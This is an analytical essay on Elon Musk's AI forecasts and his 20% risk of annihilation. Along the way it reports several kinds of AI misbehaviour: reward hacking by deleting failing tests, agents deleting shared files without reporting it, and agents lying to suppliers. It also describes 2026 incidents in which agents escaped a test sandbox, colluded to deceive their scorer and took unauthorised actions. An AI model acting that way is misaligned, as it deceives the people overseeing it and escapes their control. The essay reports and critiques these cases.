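The comparison can also make AI look weaker than it is. Brains use much of their capacity for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, and most people don't use the rest for science or engineering. AI solved the invariant subspace problem when, by Carlsmith's central estimate, the world's chips had a small fraction of humanity's computing power. So a system could surpass humanity at research long before the chips match that power, or still fall short long after they do.

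### What other forecasters expect

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were far more confident that AI would gain individual abilities than that Brundage would win the bet. They gave a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would turn published proofs into a form software can check. Each question covered only one ability and allowed two more years than the bet. But Musk's first forecast, on its stronger reading, requires nearly all of the abilities together by the end of 2027.

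Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job in February 2026. The AI failed all of his tasks, but Hong and colleagues report that he didn't expect that to remain true by the end of the decade. Ho's forecast was about one researcher's tasks, whereas Musk expects AI to outthink all of humanity at about the same time.

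## The 20% chance of annihilation

Musk has never published a calculation behind his 20% figure, which he seems to have taken from Geoffrey Hinton. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity and that he probably agreed with Hinton that it was about "10% or 20%".

Over the following year, Musk gave nearly the same number for different bad outcomes. In September 2024, he gave an 80% chance of prosperity and a 20% risk of "human annihilation" on the *All-In* podcast, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024). In the same report, he also gives 20% to a much milder problem, a "crisis of meaning" in which robots do chores so well that people don't know what to do with themselves. In Riyadh that October, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10% to 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024),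 in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*, noted that xAI was then reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $40 billion.

By the Cruz interview in March 2025, Musk was describing the disaster as killer robots, and he again put the odds at 10% to 20%. The Spectator quotes him as saying the glass is "80 to 90 percent full". His estimate in this interview is the only one of these with a deadline, which is five to ten years.

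AI improved a great deal between March 2024 and March 2025, and someone adjusting an estimate to the evidence would probably have changed it at least a little. The 20% looks more like Musk's stock figure for "unlikely, but far too likely to ignore".

By July 2026 Musk had stopped volunteering a number. When Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist reminded him of the 10% to 20% and asked whether he had changed his view, he replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to "look on the bright side", according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*. She pressed him again, and he talked about the heat death of the universe. He neither repeated the figure nor withdrew it. In Riyadh he had used almost the same words as "not zero" while giving 10% to 20%, so his estimate may not have changed, though his mood clearly had.

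### How an AI could kill everyone

Musk gave Rogan one example of how the annihilation might happen. If programmers taught an AI that misgendering was the worst thing that could possibly occur, the AI would look for a way to guarantee that nobody was ever misgendered. As long as people existed, one of them might misgender someone, so the AI would "just annihilate all humans", as Musk Wiki quotes him.

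The AI in this story understands its instructions and follows them exactly, without hating anyone. The programmers' mistake was to rank one rule above everything else. Musk chose the example for its politics, but a rule against car accidents would lead to the same outcome. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument in 2003 with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

The story is a crude description of today's systems. Companies train chatbots on huge amounts of human writing and on many people's judgments of good and bad answers, and no single rule controls what they do. The AI would also need the power to kill eight billion people before anyone stopped it, and Musk didn't explain how it would get that power. The example shows why a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the chance of annihilation is 20% or 2%.

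### Truth-seeking and its critics

Musk's remedy is to build AI that seeks the truth, even when the truth is politically unwelcome. He told Rogan that Grok was "at least aspirationally" such a system. He gave Dwarkesh Patel a fuller explanation in February 2026, starting with the danger that an AI made to say things it doesn't believe could "go insane and do terrible things". His example was HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith and also to keep them from learning about it. HAL plans to satisfy both orders by delivering the astronauts dead.

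This remedy does not fit the example he gave Rogan. An AI that killed everyone to prevent misgendering would be correct that a world without people contains no misgendering. The problem is its priorities, and learning more facts would only help it act on them.

Musk needs a further reason why an AI that loves truth would also care about people, and he gave Patel one. An AI that wants to understand the universe must be curious, he argued, and a curious AI would want to see what becomes of humanity. Mars is less interesting because it is "a bunch of rocks". In his view, an AI that wiped people out would gain slightly more identical robots but lose all the information humanity would have produced.

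Patel doubted that humans are the most interesting use of the available atoms. He said an AI could make a million varieties of robot and find those more interesting. He also pointed out that humans try to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread across it. Musk answered that humans have at least set aside protected areas for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. By that analogy, Musk's remedy would offer humanity little more than survival.

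Patel also objected that skill at finding truth in one field doesn't guarantee good values, since Soviet and Nazi physicists made real discoveries while serving terrible governments. Musk replied that people trapped in such a system may do its physics without believing in it. He cited the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who he said had been on death row in Nazi Germany. The Gestapo did arrest von Braun in 1944, but after his release he went back to building V-2 missiles for Hitler, so his case supports Patel. The people Musk described also resemble the kind of AI that worries safety researchers, one that works obediently for its makers while hiding its real views.

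The most practical objection was about training. Companies often train AI by rewarding it when an automatic checker reports that it solved a problem, and the AI can earn the reward by fooling the checker, for instance by deleting a test that its code would fail. Researchers call this reward hacking. Musk said that "reality is the best verifier", because a badly designed rocket blows up whatever anyone says about it. Patel accepted this but said that an AI could obey the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk first answered that humans already fool one another all the time, which is true but not reassuring.

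Musk's second answer was better. He wants tools that work like a software debugger, tracing an AI's mistake or attempted deception back to the stage of training that caused it, and he praised Anthropic's work on this. If they worked, such tools would directly address Patel's objection. They also differ from truth-seeking as a remedy, because engineers could use them on an AI with any aim.

Musk conceded that his approach offered "only probabilities" but said that trying was better than not trying. He said people could not expect to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. In his good outcome, therefore, AI is in charge and treats people well.

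### Building the thing he fears

Musk puts the odds of disaster at up to one in five and runs a company trying to build the technology. Beddoes asked him whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of blowing up.

Musk said he had stayed out of AI for a long time before OpenAI. OpenAI then led to Anthropic, and the competition sped everything up, which he had not intended. Since "all roads lead to acceleration", he said, he could be sad about it or "join the club".

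The argument has some force, because if several companies will build superhuman AI anyway, adding a more careful one might improve the result. But Musk's history counts against it. He says he can't affect the pace of AI, yet he had just described how a company he co-founded sped it up. He also made a separate argument that accepts the risk, telling Beddoes that even if there were a stop button, perhaps nobody should press it, because abundance was the most likely outcome. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 20% chance of killing everyone means an expected toll of about 1.6 billion deaths.

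Musk did support some precautions in the same interview. He backed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a regulator. He also suggested that leading companies hold regular calls and let competitors review their new models early.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in spring 2026 raised the question of whether xAI is one of the more careful companies. The judge told the parties not to discuss AI's dangers to humanity, and remarked that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). But Musk had testified that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. xAI also seeks a profit, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that he tried and failed to exclude its safety record.

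The questioning revealed little about xAI. OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about its "safety card", an informal name for a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that xAI publishes such documents and calls them model cards. The lawyer's wording may have confused him, though it is odd for the head of an AI company not to recognise the idea. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, agreed under questioning that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's, but *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as her "speculative opinion".

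The judge did not allow questions about particular products, which disappointed Lopatto (2026), who was live-blogging for The Verge and had looked forward to hearing about "MechaHitler" in court. Grok gave itself that name in July 2025 while posting praise of Hitler on X, days after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Loosening the political restraints had made Grok more offensive but no more truthful. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

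### How often Grok cheats

In December 2026, the safety firm Gray Swan published better evidence about Grok's honesty. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 AI models cheated as an agent on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

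Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, a rate exceeded only by Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while Google's newer Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, warns that the margins of error are wide and that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Neither point could explain the gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

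Grok looks less exceptional in a test by Andon Labs, in which each model started with $500 and ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers, though Grok misbehaved in more ways than the other two. Grok 4.7 told one supplier that another wholesaler charged $2.45 for soft drinks when the real price was $2.55, and its notes set out a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its old one had charged about a fifth less than it really had.

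Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had deliberately made the number up. So these systems could know the truth and still tell someone else a falsehood, as Patel had said they might. Similarly, an agent that cheats by tricking a scoring program may understand the program perfectly.

The results show that calling a model truth-seeking has not made it honest in its work, and that companies with other slogans have done much better. They don't refute Musk's remedy, because nobody outside xAI knows how much of Grok's training rewarded truthfulness. A model with a low score may also still behave badly outside the scenarios Gray Swan chose.

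### Other people's estimates

Musk's figure is higher than most AI researchers' estimates but typical of prominent people who worry about the risk. The estimates are hard to compare, though, because they cover different disasters over different periods.

The largest set of estimates comes from a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave their estimates in a 2022 tournament. Individuals who have given estimates include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called Musk's March 2024 estimate too conservative. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers an asteroid a greater danger than AI.

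| Who | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Median 0.38% | Extinction | By 2100 |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10% to 20% | Extinction | 30 years |
| Musk, March 2025 | 10% to 20% | Annihilation by killer robots | 5 to 10 years |
| Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
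| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction | 10 years |
| Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.999999% | "Doom" | None given |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Extinction | None given |

Musk and Hinton give the same percentages, but Hinton spreads the risk over 30 years. Over ten years, Musk's estimate implies about three times as much risk each year. The survey's median of 5% over a century comes to about 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly. Hubinger's estimate is the closest to Musk's in size and period, although he considers current models low-risk.

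The definitions of catastrophe matter as much as the time periods. The survey's definition included permanent and severe disempowerment. Musk told Beddoes that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, but he counts that future as a good outcome if people live in abundance. A researcher who regards rule by machines as severe disempowerment, even if people live comfortably, would have to put Musk's own P(doom) well above 50%.

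None of these groups has a record that settles the question, so estimates near 20% and near 2% are both defensible. The superforecasters are good at questions that resolve within a few years, but in the same tournament they gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but the company attracts people who already worry about it.

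### Why survival so far proves little

Humanity's survival in the 21 months since Musk spoke to Rogan is almost no evidence against his forecast of a 20% chance of annihilation.

A 20% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 2.2% a year. Since 21 months is 17.5% of ten years, the chance of surviving that long is 0.8 to the power of 0.175, or about 96%. By Musk's estimate, then, people would very probably still be here in December 2026.

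Someone who first thought "20%" and "no risk" equally likely should therefore lower the probability of Musk's figure only from 50% to 49% (0.96 ÷ 1.96).

Spreading the risk evenly also overstates how much we can learn from the first 21 months. Musk expects the danger to come from machines much smarter than people, and he did not expect those to exist in 2025, so by his account most of the risk lies ahead.

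### The break-ins of 2026

Near misses can be more informative than survival, and some occurred in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents built on both companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

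The Hugging Face attack resembles a small part of Musk's story. The agents pursued a goal their developers had given them, a high score, by means the developers would have forbidden. Nobody had to make them malicious or teach them a political doctrine. But they were being tested on hacking, and Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack. The attack doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, which would take systems that can overpower people who are trying to stop them.

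How much the break-ins should raise someone's estimate depends on what they expected beforehand. If such incidents are twice as likely in a world where Musk's figure is right as in a world with no risk, they would raise the 49% to about 66%, a much larger change than the one from survival. Someone who expected immature agents to break rules in either world would hardly change their estimate.
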